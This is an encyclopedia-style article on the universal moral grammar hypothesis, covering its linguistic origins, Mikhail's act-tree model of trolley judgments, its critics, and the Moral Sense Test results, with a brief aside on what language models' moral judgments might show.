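# The universal moral grammar hypothesis and moral judgment in language models

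## What the universal moral grammar hypothesis claims

The universal moral grammar hypothesis is a theory in moral psychology that all humans share an innate set of principles that generates their moral judgments. According to the theory, people apply these principles unconsciously and often could not state them. The name comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky had argued that speakers judge sentences by unconscious rules and that part of this knowledge is inborn. From the 1970s on, philosophers and psychologists tried applying the same idea to moral judgments. Much of the debate relies on people's answers to short invented dilemmas in which saving five people would result in one person's death.

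### Universal grammar in linguistics

English speakers can tell at once that "Romeo loves Juliet" is a proper sentence and "Him loves her" is not, but they usually cannot say why. Linguists call these responses judgments of grammaticality and use them as data, trying to write rules that sort sentences the way native speakers do. Meaning and familiarity do not explain the judgments. Speakers accept Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as well formed, even though it is nonsense and nobody had written it before him. A grammar in this technical sense is the set of rules in a speaker's mind that lets the speaker produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences.

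What people say is an imperfect guide to those rules, since speakers get tired or change their minds halfway through a sentence. Chomsky therefore separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A moral grammarian can discount a moral judgment that conflicts with the theory as performance, just as a linguist can discount a slip of the tongue. But unless the moral grammarian says beforehand which judgments to discount, no judgment could count as evidence against the theory.

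The case for inborn knowledge rests largely on the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) sets out. A learner has to find the right generalization among many possible ones. The speech a child hears is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, so it fits most of them, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. It is not obvious how an all-purpose learning procedure could do this. Proponents conclude that children must bring biases that are specific to language. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, give an example. English speakers shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they do not shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Nobody teaches children the exception, and according to the paper they never get it wrong. Hauser and his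 co-authors infer that children start out with a principle roughly like "the shortened form is too small to stand without a word after it". The argument is weak in its step about all-purpose learning, because it takes experiments to find out what such a learner can extract from speech.

Languages can differ even if their rules are partly inborn. The usual explanation is that universal grammar, the innate part, consists of fixed principles together with parameters, which are choices among a few options that experience settles. For example, the verb comes before its object in English but after it in Japanese. The principles make learning easier by narrowing the range of languages a child has to consider. The theory also predicts that no human language violates these principles, so a language that did would count against it.

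Linguists still dispute this picture. Usage-based linguists think that general mechanisms for tracking regularities in speech are enough to learn a language. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) contrasts this position with the nativist one. Some critics stress the diversity of languages, and linguists of Chomsky's school reply that the universals lie deeper than the surface features those critics compare.

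### From grammar to morals

The modern comparison between grammar and morality starts with the political philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971). Rawls noticed that people can judge a potentially infinite number and variety of cases, so a list of their judgments would not describe the capacity behind them. A description would have to be a set of principles that, combined with a person's beliefs about the facts, yields the judgments she makes. He compared this task to describing a native speaker's sense of grammaticalness, citing Chomsky, and concluded that the principles might be far removed from everyday moral maxims. He proposed using "considered judgments" as data, meaning the ones people make calmly and confidently with nothing to gain. This restriction plays roughly the same role in moral theory as the distinction between competence and performance plays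 in linguistics.

Rawls claimed much less than his successors. He set aside whether different people share the same principles, and thought that describing one educated person's sense of justice would be a good beginning. He also expected people to revise their judgments when they met an attractive principle that conflicted with them, until judgments and principles reached what he called reflective equilibrium. Grammatical judgments don't change this way, since nobody starts to accept "Him loves her" after reading a grammar book. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this difference. People may begin to use a moral principle consciously once researchers have uncovered it, whereas linguists who study grammatical principles still talk like everyone else. A respondent who has taken a philosophy course may therefore be applying a principle she remembers from class.

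The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a version of the analogy in 1977, and Susan Dwyer developed it in a 1999 essay on moral competence. John Mikhail, a philosopher and lawyer, turned it into a research programme. His 2000 doctoral thesis took Rawls's analogy as its title. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, a one-page conference abstract by Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), had already presented moral knowledge as a system of rules that works on a person's mental representation of an action. Mikhail draws this representation as an act tree, a diagram showing which things the agent did by doing others. Hauser, a psychologist, brought the idea to a wider public with his 2006 book *Moral Minds*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* classes the programme as a hybrid, in which biology supplies the capacity and some limits on its content, and culture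 selects a local morality within those limits.

The 1998 abstract also introduced a distinction that later work has depended on. Operative principles produce a person's judgments, whether or not she can state them, while expressed principles are the ones she cites when asked to justify a judgment. Hauser and colleagues compare operative knowledge to that of a fielder who runs to where a ball will land without needing an equation for its path. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the psychology of moral development in the 1970s and 1980s, had traced that development through the reasons people gave. If expressed principles differ from operative ones, his evidence did not show which principles produced people's judgments.

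Mikhail and colleagues reported three experiments with 125 men and women aged 18 to 60. Participants' judgments about which actions were permissible were widely shared and fitted the predictions of the act trees, but their justifications varied widely. They were consistently unable to state the principles that the researchers attributed to them, and often seemed puzzled when a small change of wording altered their own verdict. The abstract doesn't give the percentage of participants who agreed.

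### Three trolley cases and the principle of double effect

The dilemmas in these experiments come from moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing and executing an innocent man. Both would sacrifice one life to save five, yet most people approve of the driver and are appalled by the judge. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a passer-by and added two further cases, and psychologists adopted her versions.

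In Switch, a bystander can divert a trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main line, so the trolley would reach the five from the other side if the one person's body did not stop it. In Footbridge, the bystander stands above the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man in front of it.

Thomson tried testing such cases by supposing that the one person vanished just before the agent acted. In Switch the five would still survive, because the trolley could still be diverted onto the empty side track, but in Loop and Footbridge they would die. The test captures the means/side-effect distinction, which is between harm the agent needs to reach the goal and harm that only accompanies reaching it.

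| Case | What the agent does | Role of the harm | Personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverts the trolley onto one person | Side effect | No |
| Loop | Diverts the trolley onto one person whose body stops it | Means | No |
| Footbridge | Pushes one person in front of the trolley | Means | Yes |

Personal force is force that the agent's own muscles apply directly to the victim. Footbridge differs from Switch in both personal force and the role of the harm, so comparing them cannot show which difference people respond to. Loop separates the two differences because the harm is a means, as in Footbridge, but the agent uses no personal force. The agent acts in all three cases, so omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than the same harm allowed by not acting, may lower approval of all three but cannot by itself explain why people rank one above another.

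Moral grammarians think judgments in these cases follow the principle of double effect, under which harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a greater good but not as the means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the principle to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he does not intend the death. Catholic writers later gave it four conditions: the act must be good or neutral in itself; the agent must not intend the bad effect; the bad effect must not be the means to the good one; and the good must be large enough to make up for the harm. Turning the trolley in Switch meets all four, but pushing the man in Footbridge fails the third, since the five survive only because the trolley hits him.

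Neither Foot nor Thomson accepted the principle as the explanation. Foot argued that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does and should injure as few as he can, whereas the judge would have to injure one man in order to help others. Thomson answered that a mere bystander who leaves the switch alone injures nobody, and may turn the trolley nonetheless. Her own proposal was that he makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, by means that do not in themselves violate anyone's rights, while shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt. As for Loop, she could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. (In 2008 she changed her mind about Switch too, and concluded that the bystander should leave it alone.)

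These arguments were about what is right, while Mikhail's claim is about how people's minds work, so the principle of double effect could be wrong as ethics and still describe how people judge. But each philosophical proposal is also a competing hypothesis about the principle people actually use, and the hypotheses make different predictions about Loop. If people follow double effect, they should judge Loop much as they judge Footbridge, but if they respond to personal force, or to the rights Thomson describes, they should judge it much as they judge Switch.

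Another difficulty is separating the means from the harm. The agent in Loop needs a heavy body on the track, but strictly speaking he does not need the person to die. Foot ridiculed this defense with an example of cave explorers who dynamite a fat man blocking the exit and plead that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. She thought defenders of the principle would rightly reject the plea but would have considerable trouble saying where to draw the line. A psychological theory that relies on the principle also has to draw that line.

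### Four claims that travel together

Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, describes the programme's assumptions as "mentalist, modular and nativist". Together with the universality in its name, these amount to four claims: moral judgments follow unconscious rules, the rules are specific to morality, all cultures share them, and they are innate. One can accept some of these claims and reject others. For instance, people follow rules they could not state about how far apart to stand in conversation, but those rules vary between cultures and are surely learned.

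To show that judgments follow unconscious rules, a researcher needs a small set of principles that predicts verdicts on new cases, and participants who do not cite those principles. The participants' failure to cite them is weak evidence on its own, because feelings could also produce verdicts that people can't explain. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people who condemned a harmless act of incest ran out of reasons and condemned it anyway, and he concluded that a flash of feeling had produced the verdict. A rule of the kind Mikhail proposes predicts more specifically that verdicts change when the causes and intentions in a story change, and stay the same when only the phrasing does. But phrasing alone sometimes changes people's choices. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, participants preferred a certain outcome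 to a gamble by three to one when they read that 200 of 600 patients would be saved, and reversed the preference when they read that 400 would die.

In a moral grammar, the analysis of an action is supposed to come before the verdict, but another finding challenges this order. Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally; when it helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. People seem to decide whether an effect was intended partly by deciding whether it was bad. This needs an explanation, even if it does not refute the theory.

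Whether the rules are specific to morality is a separate question, because people must distinguish means from side effects whenever they try to understand someone else's plan. Hauser and colleagues suggest looking for brain damage that impairs moral judgment but leaves other reasoning intact. On the strong version of their view, emotions result from moral judgments and do not cause them, so a patient whose emotional circuits had failed should still judge normally, though he might behave badly. If people draw the same distinctions by the same processes in tasks with no moral content, that would be evidence that the rules are not specific to morality. Mikhail described the rules only as "possibly domain-specific".

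Testing the claim that all cultures share the rules requires presenting the same cases to people in many societies, including some with little exposure to Western schooling and media. Differences between societies would not automatically refute the claim, because moral grammar, like the grammar of language, may have parameters that vary by culture. Hauser and colleagues point out that every culture generally forbids killing but that cultures differ over the exceptions, and some have even demanded killings for honour. But an account with enough adjustable parameters can fit any result, so defenders of the hypothesis have to name in advance a pattern that no society will show. A reasonable candidate is regularly judging harm used as a means to be better than the same harm caused as a side effect.

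Counting societies that agree can overstate the evidence for a moral universal, and linguists face the same problem when they count languages. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed regularities of the form "if a language has X, it has Y". A naive analysis supported 174 of them. After the researchers accounted for resemblances between related and neighbouring languages, the number fell to 89, and 60 also passed a test of whether the two features had evolved together. Countries also share ancestors and neighbours, so forty that agree may amount to far fewer independent observations.

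Even a universal rule need not be innate. Verkerk and colleagues attribute the linguistic regularities that survived to shared pressures of thought and communication, which push languages towards similar solutions. Moral rules could be similar for a comparable reason, since people in every society have to live with others who can hurt them on purpose or by accident. Evidence about innateness comes from studying how early children draw a distinction and whether their upbringing could have taught it. The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus is that upbringing could not have taught it. In a well-known experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, infants who could not yet speak preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed it back. This preference is much simpler than the principle of double effect, so the result does not show where finer moral distinctions come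 from. Mikhail concluded in 2007 that no single piece of evidence for the theory was conclusive, but that together the evidence gave it at least modest support.

Language models, a new kind of learner for researchers to study, are computer programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. A base model has only this training, while a fine-tuned model is trained further to act as an assistant. Neither starts with a moral faculty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that large-scale statistical learning can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral teaching, and warns that training mostly on English text can tilt models towards Western values. If a base model drew the means/side-effect distinction in unfamiliar dilemmas, that would suggest that a general learner can pick it up from text, making it harder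 to defend the claim that experience is too poor to teach it. It would not establish that children learn it that way, because a model is trained on far more language than any child hears, including trolley problems. Failure would be ambiguous too, since the model might simply be a poor learner. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 publicly downloadable models with 2 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They found that changing the language altered the models' moral judgments without making the moral ideas they applied correspondingly local.

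### Pattern and level

Two populations can agree about morality in quite different senses. The level is the share of respondents who accept the sacrifice in a given case, and the pattern is the order in which a population ranks the cases from more to less acceptable. Suppose that surveys in two invented countries gave these shares:

| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90% | 70% | 40% |
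| Country B | 60% | 40% | 10% |

People in Country B are more reluctant by 30 points in every case, and a newspaper could fairly report that the two countries disagree about sacrificing one to save five. But both countries rank the cases in the same order, with the same gaps between them. A moral grammarian would say that people in both countries draw the same distinctions, and that something else, perhaps a general reluctance to interfere, lowers the figures in Country B.

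Suppose Country B had answered 40%, 70% and 90% instead. Both countries would average 67% over the three cases, and a survey on Loop alone would show both at 70%, but their patterns would be exact opposites. So a shared average is very weak evidence for a shared grammar, and a difference in averages is weak evidence that the countries have different grammars.

A shared pattern is better evidence, but it describes the population and may not describe anyone in it. The figures for Country A could come from a public in which 40% accept all three sacrifices, 30% accept everything except the push, 20% accept only Switch and 10% accept nothing. Only the 20% judge as the principle of double effect requires. The 40% may just be counting lives, and the 30% may be reacting to personal force. To find out how individuals judge, a researcher has to give the same person several cases, and the answer to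 one may influence the answer to the next.

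## Mikhail's formal model of trolley judgments

Linguists try to make a grammar so explicit that anyone could work out its verdicts mechanically, and Mikhail set out to write a moral grammar of this kind for trolley cases. Mikhail and colleagues called their 1998 attempt a "fragment of moral grammar", and *Universal moral grammar* outlined the main steps in 2007. Mikhail published a formal version in 2009 as a way to program a computer to match people's intuitive judgments. The most complete version is Mikhail (2011), *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, a chapter of his book *Elements of Moral Cognition*.

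### Why the story is not enough

Mikhail's argument for moral grammar starts from Rawls's point that people can judge an unlimited number of cases. A finite mind cannot store an answer to each one, so it must contain rules that produce the answers.

The rules have to work on how the reader pictures the action, not directly on the words of the story. In Switch and Loop, the agent throws the same kind of switch, with five people on one track and one on the other, so a reader who judges the two cases differently must be picturing the action differently. The text of a trolley story usually covers where people are standing, what the agent can do and what will happen to them. The reader has to infer whether the agent means to hit the one person and whether hitting him is a wrong.

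The model has two stages. Conversion rules turn the story into a structured representation of the action, and deontic rules (rules about what is forbidden, permissible or obligatory) turn that representation into a verdict. Mikhail places his theory at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, meaning that it describes the problem the mind has to solve but not how the brain solves it.

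The argument is sound, but nearly every rival theory could accept it. Even someone who thinks that a flash of anger produces the verdict has to explain how a reader comes to see a push as an attack. The argument supports the existence of structured representations but doesn't show which rules apply to them or whether those rules are innate. Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, notes that the poverty of the moral stimulus can explain how children acquire a moral grammar only if adults turn out to have one.

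### Act trees

Mikhail took the idea of an act tree from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose 1970 book *A Theory of Human Action* analysed how people do one thing by doing another. For example, a visitor rings a doorbell by pressing its button, and by ringing the bell she tells her friend that she has arrived and also wakes the baby. Goldman called this relation between acts level-generation. It runs in only one direction, since she does not press the button by ringing the bell.

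The diagram of these acts is a tree with the button press at the bottom. The trunk leads up to the visitor's goal, which is to let her friend know she has arrived. Waking the baby is a side branch because she did not press the button to wake the baby.

Mikhail defines two versions of the relation, K-generation for what an agent does knowingly and I-generation for what an agent does intentionally:

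- Act A K-generates act B if A and B are different acts, A comes before B, and A results in B.
- Act A I-generates act B if A K-generates B, and B is either the agent's goal or a step towards it.

The goal is the agent's end, and the steps towards it are means. Anything the agent K-generates without I-generating it is a side effect.

Despite its name, K-generation as defined here does not require knowledge. The philosopher Mark Phelan, reviewing *Elements of Moral Cognition*, gives the example of a child who hits a ball for the first time and breaks a neighbour's window. Hitting the ball K-generates breaking the window, but the child did not knowingly break it. Mikhail avoids the problem by assuming that the agents in his stories know what their actions will cause. Phelan replies that verdicts depend on what readers think the agent knows, which researchers would have to find out. Mikhail's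 assumption is reasonable for Switch and Footbridge, where the deaths are obvious, but a general theory of moral judgment would need a rule to decide what an agent knew.

### From story to tree

According to the model, a reader builds the tree in five steps, without being aware of any of them.

1. **Time.** She puts the events in order.
2. **Cause.** She works out which events led to which, using what she already knows about trolleys and bodies.
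3. **Good and bad effects.** She labels a death as bad and the prevention of a death as good.
4. **Intention.** She decides which effects the agent was aiming at.
5. **Legal wrongs.** She identifies any act on the tree that amounts to battery or homicide.

The first two steps already limit which events could be the agent's means to which ends. In Switch, the five are out of danger as soon as the trolley leaves the main line, before it hits the one man, so hitting him cannot be the agent's means of saving them. In Loop and Footbridge, the five are safe only after the trolley has hit the one man.

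Inferring intention is harder, because an act often has several effects and a story rarely makes clear which of them the agent wanted. Mikhail's solution is a presumption of innocence. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the reader assumes that the agent pursues good and avoids evil. The reader therefore takes saving the five to be the goal and classes a bad effect as a side effect unless the agent needed it to reach that goal. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, observed that many theories had ignored the problem of inferring intention or assumed a solution without evidence. They tested the presumption on adults and preschool children and found support for it.

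Demont (2013) objects in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* that if pursuing good is an innate instinct, wrongdoers must have defective instincts and we should treat them instead of punishing them. But the presumption describes what observers assume about people until they learn otherwise, so it does not have to be true of those people.

Joshua Knobe's case of the company chairman is a more serious problem for this step. Knobe found that moral labels influence judgments of intention, which the model allows because readers label effects as good or bad before they infer intentions. But a reader who presumed good intentions would judge that the chairman helped the environment intentionally and harmed it unintentionally, and most of Knobe's participants judged the opposite. Mikhail could reply that the presumption doesn't apply because the chairman doesn't care about the environment. That would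 explain why participants judged the help unintentional, but not why they judged the harm intentional.

The last step depends on the definition of battery. In the 2011 version, a person commits battery by touching someone without that person's express, implied or hypothetical consent. The touching can be indirect, so making a trolley hit a man is battery. Hypothetical consent matters because nobody in a trolley story asks the victim, so the reader has to infer his answer. Presumably he would have refused.

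Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, found this definition incomplete. It did not require the contact to be harmful, or require the agent to bring it about by acting and not by failing to act. He replaced it with a list of elements from American tort law:

Harmful battery = [act, intention to make harmful or offensive contact, harmful contact, no consent, no privilege]

Privilege here means a legal justification such as self-defence. Mikhail suggests that some other animals may recognize the first three elements, while only humans may understand consent and privilege as defences. The new definition also makes the distinction between acting and not acting part of battery, so a bystander who lets the trolley run into the five has not committed battery.

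### The deontic rules

Once the tree is complete, the reader applies these rules to it:

- **Prohibition of battery and homicide.** Committing either of them intentionally is forbidden.
- **Principle of double effect.** An otherwise forbidden act is permissible if four conditions hold: the agent does not directly intend that act; the agent directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones; the good effects outweigh the bad; and no morally better alternative is available.
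- **Rescue principle.** Failing to prevent an easily preventable death is forbidden, unless the rescue would put the rescuer in danger or break a more basic rule.
- **Principle of natural liberty.** Whatever is not forbidden is permissible.

The basic notion "forbidden" is enough to define "permissible" and "obligatory". An act is permissible if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden.

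Catholic writers did not include a separate condition about alternatives in their version of double effect. Mikhail's version has one, so under it a bystander would act wrongly if he turned the trolley onto one man when he could have turned it onto an empty track.

The 2009 version also covers unreasonable risks, using a method from the American legal scholar Henry Terry. The method has five variables: the chance of harm, the value of what is at risk, the value of the goal, the chance that the risky act will achieve the goal, and the chance that the goal would fail without the act. The trolley cases need almost none of this method because the deaths are certain, so the reader only has to compare five lives with one.

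### The verdicts on Switch and Footbridge

In Mikhail's version of Switch, the bystander is called Hank. The tree for what he does has five acts.

| What Hank does | By doing what | Good or bad | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the switch | Moving his arm | Neutral | Means |
| Turns the trolley | Throwing the switch | Neutral | Means |
| Saves the five | Turning the trolley | Good | End |
| Makes the trolley hit the man | Turning the trolley | Bad (battery) | Side effect |
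| Kills the man | Making the trolley hit him | Bad (homicide) | Side effect |

The trunk runs from throwing the switch through turning the trolley to saving the five. The battery and the homicide form a branch that leaves the trunk where the trolley turns. Since the tree contains a battery and a homicide, the act is permissible only if it meets all four conditions of double effect:

1. Hank does not directly intend the battery or the homicide, because both are side effects.
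2. He directly intends to save the five and does not intend the harm to the one.
3. Five lives outweigh one.
4. His only alternative is to do nothing, and then five people die.

All four conditions hold, so throwing the switch is permissible.

The agent in Footbridge is called Ian.

| What Ian does | By doing what | Good or bad | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the man | Moving his arms | Bad (battery) | Means |
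| Throws him off the bridge | Touching him | Bad (battery) | Means |
| Makes the trolley hit him | Throwing him off the bridge | Bad (battery) | Means |
| Saves the five | Making the trolley hit him | Good | End |
| Kills the man | Making the trolley hit him | Bad (homicide) | Side effect |

Here all three batteries lie on the trunk, and only the death is on a branch. Throwing the man off the bridge is forbidden because Ian directly intends prohibited acts, which violates the first condition. Five lives outweigh one, but all four conditions have to hold. The rescue principle does not oblige him to save the five either, because he could do so only by breaking a more basic rule.

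The tree for Loop differs from Hank's tree in one role. In Loop, the five survive only because the man's body stops the trolley, so the act of making the trolley hit him moves from the branch to the trunk. The agent therefore commits a battery as a means, and the verdict is "forbidden", as in Footbridge.

Mikhail handles the difficulty Foot raised with her cave explorers by classing the man's death in Ian's tree as a side effect, though this may look like a mistake. Ian doesn't need the man to die, but he does need the trolley to hit him, and making it do so is already battery. The philosopher Warren Quinn also gave up the requirement that the agent intend the harm itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that double effect intuitively condemns some acts in which the agent intends neither the harm nor anything causally very close to it.

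This solution makes the model depend heavily on the concept of battery. Demont asks how people acquire that concept. If it is innate, a young child would have to tacitly understand battery as touching without express, implied or hypothetical consent, and he finds it hard to imagine what would confirm this. If people absorb it from those around them, experience supplies the category that separates Footbridge from Switch. The model works equally well either way, so its success would not show that the grammar is innate. Mikhail and his colleagues argued in 1998 that since people cannot state some of the principles they follow, nobody can have explicitly taught them those principles. But people learn many things that nobody explicitly teaches them. Phelan considers it a substantial shortcoming that the 2011 book does not discuss at length how people acquire moral knowledge.

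### How well the model fits people's judgments

Phelan reports that participants overwhelmingly agreed with the model's verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. But these are easy tests of the model, because several competing theories predict the same verdicts. Mikhail wrote twelve trolley stories, and some of the others are better tests.

In one of them, a man called Victor throws a switch that drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path. Victor uses the man as a means just as Ian does, so the model forbids both acts. Yet 37% of participants thought Victor's act permissible, compared with 10% for Ian's. The trees differ in one way, since Ian commits three batteries and Victor, who never touches the man, commits two. Phelan doubts that this explains the gap, finding it implausible that readers think of Ian as knowing that merely touching the man causes a further effect, a battery.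 The deontic rules do not explain the gap either, because a single intended battery is enough to make an act forbidden. Personal force offers a simpler explanation, since Ian pushes the man with his own hands and Victor does not.

A verdict of permissible or forbidden does not by itself predict what share of people will give each answer. Mikhail tries to explain the majority's answer, even when the majority is tiny. In his version of Loop, only 52% judged the act impermissible. Phelan contrasts this with linguistics, where ordinary speakers overwhelmingly agree about which sentences are grammatical. If a moral grammar is part of every normal mind, its defenders need to explain why nearly half the participants in Loop gave the other answer.

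Martin thinks the minority answers are one of several patterns the model cannot explain. Men and women differ in some of their judgments, and people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. None of the deontic rules above depends on who the victim is. Martin concludes that either Mikhail has attributed the wrong rules to the moral grammar or moral judgment does not work like a grammar. The first possibility is less damaging than it sounds, because linguists often revise their rules. Mikhail could, for example, add a rule about special duties to relatives and test it on new cases.

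A more direct test is whether people represent actions the way the trees require. The words "by" and "in order to" can be used to test this, because "by" marks the causal steps in a tree and "in order to" marks the intended ones. If the model is right, people should accept the sentence "Ian made the trolley hit the man in order to save the five" but reject the same sentence about Hank. Their answers should also be related to their moral verdicts.

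Researchers tried this in an experiment published in 2015. They chose dilemmas that earlier studies had used to bring out the principle of double effect, and asked participants for moral judgments and for responses to "by" and "in order to" wording. The two sets of responses were not related in the way that moral grammarians had predicted. The researchers still considered the linguistic analogy theoretically rich, but concluded that its proposed testing methods needed revision.

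The wording may have been a poor measure of the trees. In everyday speech, someone might say that Hank killed one man in order to save five, meaning only that the man's death was a side effect of saving them. But Mikhail's theory needs some measure of the trees that does not depend on the verdicts. Without one, a researcher who finds that people condemn an act can always explain the verdict by drawing a tree with a battery on the trunk.

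Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) have since worked on such a measure. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, they developed a method for testing act trees in experiments. They applied it to a less familiar case to show how it could settle disputes about the way people represent an action, and argued that it worked better than an alternative approach. Their results support act trees as a description of how people understand actions, but the 2015 experiment is still evidence against the further claim that these representations produce moral verdicts.

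### Are the rules specific to morality?

Even if people do use act trees, they may use them for far more than morality, as the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Liane Young argued in 2011. They found that the means/side-effect distinction also influences non-moral judgments, and that it affects moral judgment through people's views about what the agent intended. The distinction between acting and failing to act affected moral judgment mainly through people's views about what the agent caused. Cushman and Young concluded that many patterns in moral judgment come from ordinary thinking about causes and intentions.

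Research on reading suggests the same. *Abstract Structural Representations of Goal-Directed Behavior* reports two experiments in which people read a description of an action sequence faster when the descriptions around it had the same structure of means and ends. Readers seem to work out that structure even when no moral question is involved. In *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, Cushman argues that the everyday concept of intentional action already links mental states, actions and consequences, and that moral judgments are sensitive to all three.

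Mikhail can accept much of this. He borrowed act trees from a general theory of action, and he never insisted that all the rules were specific to morality. His case for something specifically moral rests on the legal concepts. He holds that implicit knowledge of legal rules, including the elements of battery, best explains people's intuitions about violent acts. A reader might use general reasoning about causes and intentions to infer that Ian meant the trolley to hit the man, but she would need something more to conclude that Ian wronged him.

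That reply is consistent with a learned prohibition. It also does not show that people need the principle of double effect as a separate rule. Perhaps they condemn harm more strongly the more intentional it seems, as Cushman and Young's findings suggest. Mikhail's model also predicts that intention will affect the verdict, so evidence of that effect would not distinguish the two accounts. Cases in which people agree about what the agent intended but disagree about whether the victim consented would be more informative, because consent is one of the elements that Mikhail adds.

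Mikhail's main evidence for the importance of battery comes from reclassifying the dilemmas used by Joshua Greene, who traces many judgments against harmful sacrifices to emotion. Greene had scanned people's brains while they considered 25 "personal" dilemmas and 19 "impersonal" ones. Mikhail found that 22 of the personal dilemmas described deliberate battery or homicide, two involved rape or sexual battery, and one was a failure to rescue. Only five of the impersonal dilemmas involved battery, and it was deliberate in just one of them. The other impersonal dilemmas included tax evasion and insider trading. Mikhail concluded that Greene had compared violent crimes with a mixture of other problems, and that the emotions that showed up in the scans were responses to recognizing a violent crime.

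This is a good criticism of the materials, but it does not establish Mikhail's own view of emotion. If nearly all the personal dilemmas are both violent and upsetting, the comparison cannot show whether people are upset because they have recognized a battery or condemn the act because they are upset. Greene, in *The rise of moral cognition*, doubts that there is a distinctively moral way of thinking. He compares morality to the category of vehicles. A motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawn mower than a sailboat, but motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because of what they are for. He thinks moral thought likewise consists of ordinary mental processes that serve a common purpose.

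In 2007, Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob questioned the comparison between morality and language. They asked whether moral competence is a separate module, whether it has a hierarchical structure like that of grammar, and whether cultures differ morally because they set parameters differently. They concluded that concepts from formal grammar were of limited value for studying moral judgment, its development or its diversity. Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser replied in 2008.

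Mikhail's 2007 article, published a few months before the critique, partly answers it. Mikhail claimed only that the moral faculty resembles the language faculty "in some respects", so differences between the two are not enough to refute him. The trees also supply the hierarchy that Dupoux and Jacob asked about, although it may belong to action in general and not to morality. The formal model offers less on cultural diversity. Its deontic rules for Switch and Footbridge contain no parameters, so if they are innate and universal, people in every society should accept turning the trolley more readily than pushing the man.

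## The Moral Sense Test: web volunteers judge four trolley cases

Researchers tested this prediction with the Moral Sense Test, a Harvard University website where about 5,000 volunteers from 120 countries judged trolley cases between September 2003 and January 2004. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, including Mikhail, compared the answers to four of the cases and asked some of the volunteers to explain their judgments. The volunteers found the site through press coverage, online forums or word of mouth. The cases were in English, and most volunteers came from English-speaking countries.

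Each volunteer read four stories in random order: three dilemmas and a control with an easy answer. In one control, a train driver can save five people by switching to an empty track. The researchers excluded the 2.7% of volunteers who failed a control. Their main analysis used only the first story each volunteer judged, so that one answer could not influence the next. Different people therefore judged each case, so the comparison describes the population rather than individuals.

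### Denise and Frank, Ned and Oscar

Denise's story is a version of Switch, Frank's of Footbridge and Ned's of Loop. Oscar's story is a variation on Ned's.

| Agent | What the agent can do | Role of the harm | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turn the train onto one person | Side effect | 89% |
| Frank | Push a heavy man in front of the train | Means | 11% |
| Ned | Turn the train onto a heavy man whose body slows it | Means | 56% |
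| Oscar | Turn the train onto a man standing in front of a heavy object that slows it | Side effect | 72% |

Besides the role of the harm and the physical contact, Denise and Frank also differ in that Frank exposes the man to a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Any of these three differences could explain why volunteers judged the two cases differently. Only the second pair, Ned and Oscar, isolates the principle of double effect, because both men throw a switch to redirect a train that is already out of control, and the cases differ in what slows it. Without the man on the track, the five would die in Ned's case, but in Oscar's the object behind the man would still save them.

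Its effect was much smaller. The researchers measured each difference with a statistic called w, which for comparisons like these is 0 if the story has no influence on the answers and 1 if it determines them completely. It comes from the chi-square statistic, a measure of how far the answers depart from what one would expect if the story made no difference:

w = √(chi-square ÷ number of participants)

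For Denise and Frank this gives √(1,615.96 ÷ 2,646), or 0.78. For Ned and Oscar it gives √(72.35 ÷ 2,612), or 0.17. The odds of accepting the sacrifice were about 65 times as high for Denise as for Frank, but only about twice as high for Oscar as for Ned.

Even the second pair is not tightly matched. The words "heavy object" refer to the man himself in Ned's story and to a thing behind him in Oscar's. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May 2014) reports Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich's suggestion that this wording makes Ned's victim seem less human and so makes the sacrifice look worse. Oscar's story also adds that the driver has fainted and the train is moving very fast. These details may have only small effects, but the gap to be explained is also small, at 16 percentage points.

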